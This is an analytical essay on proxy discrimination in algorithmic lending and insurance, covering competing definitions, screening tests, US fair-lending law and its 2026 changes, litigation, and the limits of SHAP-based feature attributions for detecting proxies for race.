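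### Whether the reason for the use matters

Datta's definition applies regardless of why a model finds a proxy useful, but that reason is central to Prince and Schwarcz's definition. They count a practice that harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the discriminator at least partly because of its connection with the protected attribute.

In the example of the two lenders whose reports looked the same, postcode would reveal race in both cities if most of the former factory workers in the first city were Black. If both models then computed whether an applicant lives in a Black area and used the result in their decisions, both would have proxy use in Datta's sense. Only the second lender would be engaging in proxy discrimination as Prince and Schwarcz define it, because in the first city postcode predicts default through the factory's closure and not through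 race.

A medical example from Tschantz supports asking why a model uses a feature. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant is associated with race, and a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia will rely heavily on the test. It seems odd to call the test a proxy for race, however strong the association, when the variant itself is what matters for the disease.

An auditor who has data on race can test why a model relies on postcode by training it twice, once with race as an input and once without. If the model relies on postcode much less when it also has race, postcode was probably standing in for race. The comparison can mislead when two inputs are equally informative. Ridge regression, a common method that keeps a model's weights small, gives such an input a weight of 1 when it is alone and 0.5 when the other is included. Each input then looks like a proxy for the other, and the auditor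 needs outside knowledge to decide between them.

Other definitions depend on intention, or on whether the final decisions differ between groups. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, has a policy of bringing disparate impact cases only if the overall outcome also differs between groups. An employer that masked its hiring the way the bank masks its lending could pass that check.

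Tschantz concludes that proxy discrimination is a cluster of related concerns with no single correct definition, and that any definition precise enough to support a ban will either be artificially narrow or rule out almost all classification. That seems right as a warning to legislators, but an auditor still has to choose what to look for. Prince and Schwarcz's definition is closer to a prohibited objective, because it concerns what the proxy is useful for. Datta's is easier to apply to a finished model, because the auditor doesn't have to explain why postcode predicts default.

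### A local test for revealing values

Lenders usually screen features before they build a model, when there is no proxy use to detect. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for this stage that measures only proxy capacity. Sharma objects to using definitions like Prince and Schwarcz's for screening because they make whether a feature counts as a proxy depend on one prediction task. Sharma works at Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

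For a feature with categories, such as occupation, the test calculates the share of people in each category who belong to the protected group. For a numerical feature, such as income, it divides the range into regions and calculates the same share for each. It flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold *T*.

Using the same threshold for every group would treat small groups unfairly, because proxies for them would almost always pass. If a group makes up half the population, a region where 95% of people are members is 19 times as likely to contain a given member as a given non-member. If the group makes up 3%, the region has to be about 614 times as likely to contain a given member before members make up 95% of its people.

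Sharma instead fixes the strength of the evidence, *B*, which is how many times more likely members are than non-members to fall in the region. The threshold for a group with base rate *π* (its share of the population) follows from Bayes' rule:

*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*)

For *B* = 19, the threshold is 9.5/10 = 0.95 at a base rate of 0.5 and 0.57/1.54, or about 0.37, at a base rate of 0.03. A feature can therefore count as a proxy for a small group even if most people in its most revealing region are not members, because the share of members there is still far higher than in the whole population.

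Sharma's simulations show why averages can hide such regions. They use 10,000 records and a group that makes up 20% of the population. In one case, a feature has a weak, smooth relationship with membership, and even in the tenth of records where it most strongly indicates membership, only 31% are members. In another, about 1% of people have a certain trait, and 92% of them are members. Mutual information with membership is 0.014 in both cases. Having the rare trait is nearly conclusive evidence of membership, but lacking it is almost uninformative, and the 99% who lack it dominate the average. A model can still use the trait to single out the 1% who have it.

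A search for the most extreme region has the opposite weakness, since small groups produce extreme shares by chance. In the Adult data, Weerts and colleagues found that all 23 people born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Sharma recommends using a cautious lower estimate of the share and correcting for the number of regions tested.

The choice of *B* matters at least as much. In Californian census data, Sharma flags education as a proxy for membership of "some other race", a group with a base rate of 11.7%. Among people without a high-school diploma, the lower estimate of the group's share is 0.29, just above the threshold of 0.28 for *B* = 3. At *B* = 19 the threshold would be about 0.72, and education would not be flagged. Sharma suggests using accepted features, such as credit scores, as reference points but leaves *B* to the lender, who could set it high enough to clear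 the features it wants to keep.

Lenders also rarely know their applicants' race, so they estimate it, often from surname and address. These estimates make the differences between regions look smaller, so Sharma lowers the threshold. This correction assumes that errors in the estimates are unrelated to the feature under test. That assumption fails for postcode if the lender used addresses to estimate race.

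### Why a screen of single features misses complex proxies

Suppose a lender records two yes-or-no facts about each applicant. For Black applicants the two answers always match, and for white applicants they always differ. In both groups, half the applicants answer yes to each question. If the groups are the same size, half the people who give any particular answer are Black, so each feature scores 0.5 on Sharma's test, below the threshold of 0.95. But the two answers together identify every applicant's race, and a model that accepts only people whose answers differ would accept all the white applicants and none of the Black ones.

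The two features contain information about race only in combination, so measuring each one better would not help the auditor. A decision tree can easily use this information by checking whether the two answers match, but a model that only adds up weighted inputs cannot make that check.

The auditor could screen combinations as well, but 100 features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and some of these will seem to reveal race by chance. The auditor could instead screen all the features together, but Datta and colleagues observe that redundant encoding is so common that this would flag most models, including those that never compute anything resembling race.

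Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass the test and still together reveal group membership, and relies on checks for unequal outcomes to limit that risk. Those checks would catch the model that accepts only applicants whose answers differ, but they could miss a masked version that used the same two answers to identify Black applicants and then offered loans only to the ones who did not want a loan.

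## Proxy discrimination in insurance and credit

Under American law, an applicant can accuse a lender of two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means that the lender treated her worse because of a protected attribute such as race. Disparate impact means that a policy that never mentions race harms one group more than others without a legitimate reason. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 employment case, and has since decided statute by statute whether to allow them.

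### Between treatment and impact

A lender that uses postcodes to keep out Black applicants commits disparate treatment, as redlining firms did, but one whose algorithm selects postcode on its own may have no such aim. Swisher notes in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* that the constitutional test of intent requires a decision to be made "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A statistical procedure has no intent, and although the people who built or bought it might intend to discriminate, an applicant would need evidence of that intent.

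Disparate impact doesn't require intent, but the applicant generally has to identify the practice that causes the disparity. In a model with a hundred features, the disparity may come from many of them acting together. If she singles out postcode, the lender can answer that postcode is a legitimate predictor of default. Both lenders whose reports looked the same could give this answer, and the racial gaps in their approval rates could be equally large.

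Swisher proposes that the law presume discrimination whenever the mutual information between a model's classifications and a protected attribute exceeds a set threshold. An applicant would no longer need to identify the feature responsible. But the test would treat the two lenders alike if their decisions had the same mutual information with race. It would also pass the bank that masked its lending, because that bank approved both races at the same rate.

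### Why prediction finds proxies

Prince and Schwarcz argue that unintentional proxy discrimination by AI is "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids the use of a trait that helps predict what the firm wants to know, and the permitted data offer no more direct way to capture the same information. They call such a trait "directly predictive".

The argument depends on how learning algorithms differ from human underwriters. A person who builds a traditional statistical model starts with a hypothesis about why each variable matters, and a reviewer can usually prevent accidental proxies by questioning obvious ones such as postcode. A learning algorithm works without one and uses any trace of the forbidden trait that improves its predictions.

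Some invented numbers for their example of a life insurer and a Facebook group concerned with BRCA gene variants show how this works. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 carriers of a variant die while their policies are in force, compared with 10 in every 1,000 other customers. Suppose also that 40% of the group's members are carriers, but only 1% of everyone else. The expected deaths per 1,000 customers are then

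members: 0.40 × 20 + 0.60 × 10 = 14

non-members: 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.1

An algorithm that has data on group membership but not genetic test results will predict about 39% more claims from members, so the insurer will charge them more, even though most of them do not carry the variant. If the algorithm also had the test results, membership would not improve its predictions, because in this example carriers die at the same rate whether or not they belong to the group.

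Insurance is especially exposed to this problem because legislators often forbid insurers to use traits that predict claims, such as genetic variants and pre-existing conditions. Legislators may want healthy and sick people to share the cost of illness, for instance, or worry that people will avoid useful genetic tests if the results can raise their premiums. Whether the life insurer in the example has broken the law depends on where it operates. A federal statute bars health insurers and employers from discriminating by genetic information, but Prince and Schwarcz note that state rules for life insurers are inconsistent.

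### Correlates that predict risk in their own right

One reply is that many inputs correlate with a protected attribute but predict risk for unrelated reasons. Annual mileage could be an example. Suppose that every 100 high-mileage drivers make 12 claims a year and every 100 low-mileage drivers make 6, whatever their sex. If 60% of men and 40% of women drive high mileages, men will make 9.6 claims per 100 drivers and women 8.4. An insurer that prices by mileage will charge men more on average, but mileage is not standing in for sex, because it predicts claims just as well among men alone or women alone.

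In this example, sex would look like a useful predictor to an insurer without mileage data, but it adds nothing once mileage is in the model. Prince and Schwarcz's argument is consistent with this because it covers only information that permitted data cannot capture more directly. An insurer can therefore sometimes rely less on proxies by collecting better data about the risk itself, though the new data may encode other protected attributes.

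A 2017 study by Schwarcz, Darcy Steeg Morris and Joshua Teitelbaum provides some evidence for the reply. They found that one car insurer's credit-based scores were not acting as a proxy for customers' incomes. The result covers only one insurer, and a score that is not a proxy for income could still be a proxy for race.

Many inputs probably fall between the BRCA group and mileage. They predict risk partly in their own right and partly through a protected attribute. Prince and Schwarcz suggest requiring firms to use statistical methods that isolate what each input predicts in its own right. In one method, the insurer includes the protected attribute when it fits the model, so that other inputs don't have to act as proxies for it. The insurer then enters the same value of that attribute for every customer when it sets prices. Membership in the BRCA group would then no longer affect the premium.

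To do this, the firm must know the protected attribute for the people in its training data, and often it doesn't. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains that federal rules generally bar lenders from collecting applicants' race or ethnicity except for mortgages, where the law requires it. The bar is meant to keep race out of lending decisions, but it also makes it harder to find out whether race has entered them through a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz therefore also propose that firms collect and disclose data on protected attributes.

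### State insurance rules

Colorado has gone furthest towards a rule aimed at this problem. Its Senate Bill 21-169, enacted in July 2021, is meant to protect consumers from unfair discrimination that results from insurers' use of external data, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado gears up to add AI regulations for health insurance*. These data include credit scores, purchasing habits, social media habits and educational attainment. For car insurers they also include telematics, the records of how someone drives, so the law covers even this more direct measure of risk.

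The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) implements part of the statute. The first version applied to life insurers from November 2023, and the amended version added car and health insurers in October 2025. The regulation mainly requires documentation. An insurer that uses external data must keep an inventory of its models, with a "clearly stated" purpose for each, and must record its reasons for any material change. The board or one of its committees must oversee the arrangements. Each year an officer must sign a report of no more than ten pages attesting that the insurer complies, or the insurer must submit a plan to correct the failings.

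The record of purposes could help an auditor look for a prohibited objective, since a finished pricing plan does not show how the insurer chose its multipliers. But the insurer writes the record itself, and the framework addresses discrimination by race, not aims such as charging loyal customers more. The regulation comes closest to requiring explanations in its rules on complaints, under which insurers must give people the information they need to take "meaningful action" after an adverse decision. That could help someone correct mistaken information about her, but it would not tell her whether correct information was serving as a proxy for her race.

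Colorado also planned to require tests. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, a 2023 draft for life insurers, has separate sections on estimating customers' race and ethnicity, testing approval decisions, testing premiums and testing individual variables. The approval and premium tests are outcome tests, while the variable tests examine inputs. By June 2026, nearly five years after the statute, the state had still not adopted any testing standards. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that regulators reissued guidance that month telling insurers they need not describe such tests in their annual reports until the standards exist, though the other requirements still apply.

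New York's main document is Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, from 2024. Xin and colleagues group it with Colorado's draft as frameworks that explicitly contemplate inferring people's race from other data to assess fairness. This points towards outcome tests, since an insurer does not need to estimate its customers' race just to list the inputs its model relies on.

Connecticut may also require insurers to test their AI systems continually. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported in December that the state's proposal would also make insurers maintain a way to halt unauthorised actions by these systems. Continued testing would suit models that insurers retrain often, because a model that passed last year may now rely on a new proxy.

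### Federal credit rules

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the main federal law on discrimination in lending. Congress passed it in 1974 to prohibit discrimination by sex or marital status, and in 1976 extended it to race, religion, age and other attributes. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", meaning disparate-impact liability, to apply to lending. Its official commentary warned that even neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be challenged on this ground.

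The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency now responsible for the regulation, reversed this position in April 2026. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) deletes the old language and states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. The change, which was due to take effect in July, followed a 2025 executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

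The CFPB's argument is mostly about statutory wording. When the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims, it has looked for phrases about the consequences of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids only discrimination "on the basis of" certain attributes. The CFPB concludes that this language refers to a lender's reasons, not the effects of its policies.

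Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Some critics replied that *Griggs* had used "on the basis of" when describing disparate impact, and that Congress chose the phrase a few years later with that case in mind. A Senate report on the 1976 law supports them, saying that courts and agencies may consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives, and citing *Griggs* as a guide. The Supreme Court has also allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that contains no phrase about effects. The CFPB answers that the Court barely explained that decision and that the lending statute has no neighbouring provision about effects that would support the same reading. The Court has never decided whether the lending statute allows disparate-impact claims.

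The most important change for proxies is in the official commentary, which now says that the Act covers neutral criteria only if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected characteristic. A lender still breaks the law if it picks postcode in order to exclude Black applicants but not, at least as the CFPB reads the Act, if its algorithm reconstructs race from shopping habits without anyone intending it. If an auditor then told the lender what its algorithm was doing, and the lender kept it because it predicts well, the lender would be acting in spite of the harm and not because of it. Under the constitutional standard that Swisher describes, it might therefore still escape liability.

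The new commentary also states that credit scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively" and so avoid problems of disparate treatment. This is true of a system that applies one formula to everyone, but that formula can still reconstruct an applicant's race.

How much protection borrowers lose is unclear. Prince and Schwarcz had already listed traditional disparate-impact liability among the ineffective remedies for proxy discrimination by AI. A lender can defend a proxy by citing its legitimate interest in predicting default, and that defence gets stronger as the proxy predicts better. But the threat of liability gives lenders a reason to test their models for racial gaps, including unintended ones.

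Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some states have their own rules. New Jersey's took effect in December 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in 2026, arguing that it pushes lenders towards taking race into account, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The CFPB gave a similar reason for its own change. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

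The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers are challenging the CFPB's rule in a federal suit they filed on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360 describes it as the second such suit in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Federal credit law requires a lender that refuses a loan to give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. "Length of employment" could be an accurate reason even if the model uses employment history partly as a proxy for race. The lender does not have to show what its model infers about race, and the 2026 rule leaves federal credit law with no general outcome test.

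### How cases came to light

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, the plaintiffs alleged that the company's algorithmic tools for processing insurance claims produced statistically significant racial disparities. In September 2023, a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss a disparate-impact claim under one provision of the Fair Housing Act, but it dismissed claims under two others and left the plaintiffs free to try again. The surviving claim rested on alleged outcomes and did not depend on explaining how the tools weighed their inputs. The court decided only whether the claim could proceed, not whether State Farm had discriminated.

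The best-known credit example is older and did not involve a scoring model. In 2013 the CFPB took action against Ally Bank over racial disparities in car loans whose interest rates dealers could mark up at their discretion. Ally had no record of its borrowers' race, so the agency inferred it from other information and compared the inferred groups. Similar cases against other lenders followed between 2014 and 2016. Xin and colleagues describe the controversy over whether such estimates were reliable enough to support actions with heavy legal and financial consequences. Under its new reading of the Act, the CFPB could not bring an action based on disparities alone, however good its estimates of race.

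A lawsuit over hiring software shows how the evidence a plaintiff needs depends on the legal claim. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, applied for more than a hundred jobs through a screening platform made by the software company Workday and was rejected every time. Some of the rejections arrived at two in the morning, when no human was reviewing applications. Swisher reports that the court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but not his disparate-impact claims, which were still pending when Swisher's essay appeared. The pattern of rejections was enough to begin a case about effects, but Mobley had no comparable evidence of what anyone at Workday intended.

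The other suit, *Harper v. Sirius XM Radio*, filed in August 2025, starts with the software's inputs. The complaint alleges that the company used software that ranked job applicants by details that correlate with race, including their postcodes, schools and employment history. Those correlations show at most that the inputs could act as proxies for race, so the complaint also alleges that the software excluded a disproportionate number of African American applicants. The plaintiff still has to show that the inputs led to the exclusions.

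Swisher describes a widely used health care algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores because it treated past spending on patients' care as a measure of how much they needed. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem in 2019 by comparing the model's target with what its users needed to know. The algorithm could have predicted spending perfectly and still underestimated the needs of patients on whom the health system had spent less. A list of its most important inputs would not have revealed this, because the mistake was in what the developers had trained it to predict.

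The cases against State Farm, Ally and Workday started from outcomes. Only the case against Sirius XM started from inputs, and the plaintiff there needed outcomes as well. Internal documents mattered most in the Allstate cases because the parties disputed the insurer's reasons for its prices. No feature attribution report supplied by a company revealed the problem in any of these cases. That is weak evidence against such reports, since a firm can find and fix a proxy in its own model without outsiders hearing of it, and regulators do much of their work in private. But the CFPB's new commentary makes intent decisive in federal credit cases, and an account of how a model weighs its inputs cannot show why a lender chose to use the model.

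## What feature attributions reveal about a proxy

Suppose an auditor receives an honest SHAP report on a model that uses permitted inputs to sort applicants by race. What the auditor can learn from the report depends on how SHAP calculates each attribution, especially how it treats inputs it leaves out.

### How SHAP divides the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. If the players join a team one at a time, each player's contribution is how much the payoff rises when they join, which may depend on who is already on the team. A player's Shapley value is their average contribution over every possible order of joining.

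SHAP treats a model's inputs as the players and its output for one applicant as the payoff. Let *v*(*S*) be the output we would expect if we knew only the inputs in the set *S*. In a model with *d* inputs, the value for input *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The second is what *i* adds when it joins them.

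The baseline is the model's average output over a reference group of cases, which is our best guess of the output when we know none of the inputs. SHAP values are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and the baseline. In the earlier lender example, the four values added up to −15, the gap between the applicant's score and the average. SHAP values are also linear, so if a model adds together a separate function of each input, the value for postcode depends only on the postcode function.

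These properties determine how to divide the credit once we have *v*, but there is more than one way to calculate *v*.

### Two ways to leave an input out

A model needs a value for every input, so SHAP simulates leaving out postcode by filling in postcodes from other cases and averaging the model's outputs. The interventional version draws the absent inputs independently of the present ones, so it may give a 20-year-old applicant a thirty-year credit history. The conditional version avoids this by drawing the absent inputs from cases that share the present values.

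According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), interventional feature attribution measures how the prediction would change if someone set an input to its baseline value. Conditional feature attribution measures how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the input's value. The two can differ sharply for an input that the model doesn't use but that correlates with one it does. The interventional method always gives such an input zero because changing it doesn't affect the output. The conditional method can give it credit because knowing its value may still help predict the output.

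Researchers disagree about whether the conditional or interventional version is better. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes two sides of the debate. One values indirect influence because it can expose redlining, while the other finds it paradoxical to credit an input that the model doesn't use. Both versions also have practical drawbacks. The conditional version requires a second model of how the inputs relate to one another. The interventional version tests the model on impossible applicants, who are unlike any in its training data, and its behaviour on them affects the explanations of real applicants, which a dishonest lender can exploit.

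An auditor may not know which version the software calculated. Popoola and Sheppard define SHAP by the conditional formula, as did the paper that introduced it. But Kumar and colleagues note that KernelSHAP, a common program that works with any model, approximates the interventional version. TreeSHAP, a program for models built from decision trees, estimates conditional values, but it derives them from the trees and so gives no credit to a column the trees never use. An auditor who added race to the data and ran either program would see a zero beside it, even if the model was using proxies for race.

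### A model that sorts by race

The earlier lender with two yes-or-no questions makes a good test. The answers always differ for white applicants and always match for Black applicants, but across all applicants each answer is yes half the time, independently of the other. Let 1 stand for yes and 0 for no, and let *Z* be 1 for white applicants and 0 for Black applicants. The model outputs 1 (accept) when the answers differ and 0 when they match, so its output always equals *Z*.

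Take an applicant who answered yes and then no, the point (1, 0). The model accepts her, and its average output is 0.5, so SHAP has 0.5 to divide. If we know only one of her answers, the other is equally likely to match it or differ from it, and the expected output is still 0.5. Once we know both, it rises to 1. Whichever answer comes second therefore gets the whole 0.5, and each comes second in half of the orders:

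½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25

The interventional and conditional versions agree here because the answers are independent. For every other applicant, each answer also gets 0.25 or −0.25. A chart of average importance would show two equal bars. Neither answer alone correlates with race.

Suppose a lender in another city uses the same model, but race there is unrelated to the answers, even in combination. This lender accepts half the applicants of each race. Its SHAP report is identical to the first lender's, because the calculation uses only the model and the distribution of its inputs.

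The auditor in the first city now obtains each applicant's race and adds it as a third column, which the model never reads. Interventional SHAP gives race a value of 0 and leaves each answer at 0.25. Conditional SHAP gives a different result because race alone is enough to predict the output. For the applicant at (1, 0), the table shows what each input adds in each of the six orders.

| Order in which we learn the inputs | First answer | Second answer | Race |
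|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, second answer, race | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First answer, race, second answer | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second answer, first answer, race | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second answer, race, first answer | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Race, first answer, second answer | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Race, second answer, first answer | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/3 |

Race now has two-thirds of the credit, though the model and the applicant have not changed. What the report shows therefore depends on which version the auditor uses and whether the auditor has data on race.

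### False alarms and diluted credit

An auditor who has data on race can use conditional SHAP, but it can give credit to race or sex even when the model uses no proxy for them. In the earlier mileage example, men made more claims than women only because more of them drove high mileages. Suppose that there are equal numbers of men and women, which makes the average 9 claims per 100 drivers, and that the insurer's model uses only mileage. For a high-mileage man, the model predicts 12 claims, 3 more than the average. Learning his sex first raises the expected prediction from 9 to 9.6, but learning it after his mileage changes nothing. Conditional SHAP averages these two effects and gives his sex 0.3 of the 3 claims, although the model uses neither sex nor a proxy for it.

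Attributions also depend on how many columns carry the same information. Kumar and colleagues show that when a sensitive feature and a permitted one match perfectly, an audit gives different figures depending on whether it counts them as one input or two. Suppose that postcode adds 10 points to an applicant's score, independently of everything else, and that it matches race exactly. Conditional SHAP gives postcode all 10 points if race is not in the data and 5 points if it is. If ten columns all carried the same information, each would get one point, and an auditor who looked only for large attributions might miss all ten.

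*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) shows on real data that the explanations depend on how the method fills in absent inputs and which defendants it compares. It applies several versions of Shapley values to COMPAS, a statistical model that scores the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. Age and prior offences dominated the explanations when the method drew absent inputs based on the present ones. There was more evidence of racial bias when it drew them independently and compared defendants only with a relevant group.

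The choice may matter less to an auditor who looks at many cases together. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compared the two versions using SHAP's program for linear models. They gave different values for individual cases, but the differences largely disappeared when whole distributions of SHAP values were compared. The choice would still matter for the two-question model, where race gets zero for every applicant under one version and plus or minus one third for every applicant under the other.

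An auditor with data on race can also leave race out of the calculation and compare SHAP values between groups afterwards. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) builds a fairness test on SHAP values. Such a comparison would expose the two-question model, because each answer gets a SHAP value of 0.25 for every white applicant and −0.25 for every Black applicant. But by completeness, the average gaps for the individual inputs add up to the gap in average output, which an outcome test would measure directly. The breakdown also shows which inputs produce that gap.

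The comparison would still miss the bank that masked its lending by accepting interested applicants from white areas and uninterested ones from Black areas. The bank accepts half the applicants in each racial group. In both groups, postcode and interest each have a SHAP value of 0.25 for accepted applicants and −0.25 for rejected ones, so the distributions of SHAP values are identical.

### What a figure implies about the model's response

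Auditors may have a more basic problem than being unable to link an input to race. They also assume that an input with an attribution near zero has little effect on the decision. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions cannot generally support this assumption.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a score rises with an applicant's distance from the city centre or stays flat, at least for distances close to the applicant's own. The auditor applies a rule to the attribution, such as "call it flat if the figure is below 1". Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by the share of flat models it recognises and the share of rising models it recognises, taking the worst case for each over all the models the lender might have. An auditor who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 50% on both, for a total of 100%.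 Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule can achieve a higher total if the attribution method is complete and linear. The result covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method widely used with neural networks.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the input varies continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes some cases outside the small range the auditor is asking about. Second, the lender's class of models is rich enough to include models that behave in the specified way within that range and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

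The proof relies on the baseline, which here is the average score. Linearity lets us ignore the other inputs and consider models that depend only on distance. Completeness then requires the attribution for distance to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. Suppose the applicant scores 45 and the score rises steeply with distance nearby. We can change the average by changing the scores of people who live much further away, without changing scores near this applicant. An average of 60 gives an attribution of −15, and an average of 45 gives zero. We can do the same with a model that is flat near the applicant. A steep model and a flat one can therefore have the same attribution, and any rule that uses only the attribution must treat them alike.

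This is a worst-case result. Without knowing more about the model, an auditor has no guarantee that attributions are reliable, though they may still be reliable for some of the models a lender is likely to train. The proof also does not directly cover boosted trees, which are common in credit scoring, because their outputs change in steps rather than along straight lines. With enough steps, though, boosted trees can very closely approximate the functions that the proof uses.

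Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on five standard tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three standard image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and used attributions for twenty cases to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. They found the true answers by changing the input and rerunning the network.

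SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Simpler methods that examine the model's behavior only near a given case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, though no method did well on images. The tabular results are more relevant to a lender's auditor. They suggest that contrived models don't fully explain SHAP's poor performance, and that another method may work when the model is fairly simple.

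The remedy they propose is to query the model directly. To learn whether distance matters, the auditor changes it many times and observes the scores. If the score cannot change faster than a known rate *L*, the chance of detecting an effect of size *ε* within a range *δ* after *n* random queries is at least

1 − (1 − 2*ε* / *Lδ*)ⁿ

With *L* = 1 and a range of 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance of detecting an effect of 0.01. The number of queries needed grows very quickly when several inputs can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, with ten inputs, an auditor needs roughly 20,000 queries to detect a similar effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. Running that many queries is feasible for a credit model, which can score thousands of cases in seconds.

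Two lenders used the two-question model, and one of them was sorting applicants by race. An auditor with unlimited queries still could not tell which one, because in both cities changing either answer always reverses the decision.

### Rankings that change when the lender retrains

Auditors often rely more on the ranking of inputs than on their attribution values. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) examine what happens to rankings when a lender retrains its model on correlated inputs. They define three desirable properties of a ranking. A faithful ranking follows the order of importance in the model being explained. A stable ranking is the same for every retrained version. A complete ranking orders every pair of inputs without ties, which differs from the completeness of SHAP values.

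When two inputs carry much the same information, a learning algorithm may rely mainly on either one. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces one that relies more on the debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking must put one of these inputs above the other. If the ranking is also stable, it puts the same input higher for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of the models. Therefore, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

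Caraker and colleagues tested how often correlated inputs swap places in attribution rankings when a model is retrained. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They looked at pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 and counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 inputs. Because a single unstable pair was enough, many of these datasets may have rankings that are mostly stable.

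In a simulated credit dataset with five correlated forms of income, such as salary and bonus, 43% of rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models the lender used. But data on 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, an online lender, contained no unstable pairs. An applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age mattered about three times as much, so it always ranked higher. Instability requires inputs that are similarly important as well as correlated.

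Caraker and colleagues conclude that if a proxy and a harmless input meet both conditions, an audit of a single model is a "coin flip". This is true of the training process but could mislead readers about a model already in use. Two auditors who apply the same exact method to that model and the same data will get the same ranking. If postcode comes first, the model does give it more weight by that measure. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed training procedure with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking. However, a report on this year's model may not apply after the lender retrains it, and a lender could also keep retraining until it gets a report it likes.

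One remedy is to train many models, often 25, and average each input's importance across them. In simulations, this reduced how often pairs of correlated inputs changed order in the ranking from 16–19% to 3–4%. The method doesn't produce a complete ranking, because inputs that are interchangeable in training are tied.

Averaging SHAP values over retrained models loses some information about the model in use. If that model relies heavily on postcode while others rely on income, the average may show the two as equal. Caraker and colleagues suggest giving the model's own SHAP values, with a warning, when someone needs to understand that particular model. The average could be more useful to an auditor who wants to know what the training process tends to reward, but that auditor needs the lender's data and training code as well as query access.

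### When attributions work

Attributions are at their best with linear models. If a score is a sum of weighted inputs, the interventional SHAP value of each input is

*φ*ᵢ = *β*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − E[*X*ᵢ])

where *β*ᵢ is its weight, *x*ᵢ is the applicant's value and E[*X*ᵢ] is the average value. The figure shows exactly how the input affects the score, and Bilodeau and colleagues agree that all the methods they studied recover a linear model's behaviour. If the auditor also knows applicants' race, the figures divide the racial gap in scores precisely. Suppose that a neighbourhood index has a weight of 0.2 and white applicants average 30 points higher on it. The index then accounts for 6 points of the gap. The auditor still needs other evidence to decide whether the index predicts default through race or for some other reason.

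More complex models can also yield useful attributions, according to the largest study of lenders' explainability tools. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, worked with FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, to test tools from seven companies and free alternatives on the same credit models. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs, and all were trained on real credit records.

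One task was to identify the inputs behind disparities between groups. The researchers checked each tool's answer by giving the groups the same distribution of the inputs it had identified and measuring how much of the disparity disappeared. They also compared those inputs with randomly chosen ones and with close correlates. Some tools identified inputs that accounted for a sizeable part of the disparity, and clearly more than the random inputs or close correlates did. Others did no better than random choice.

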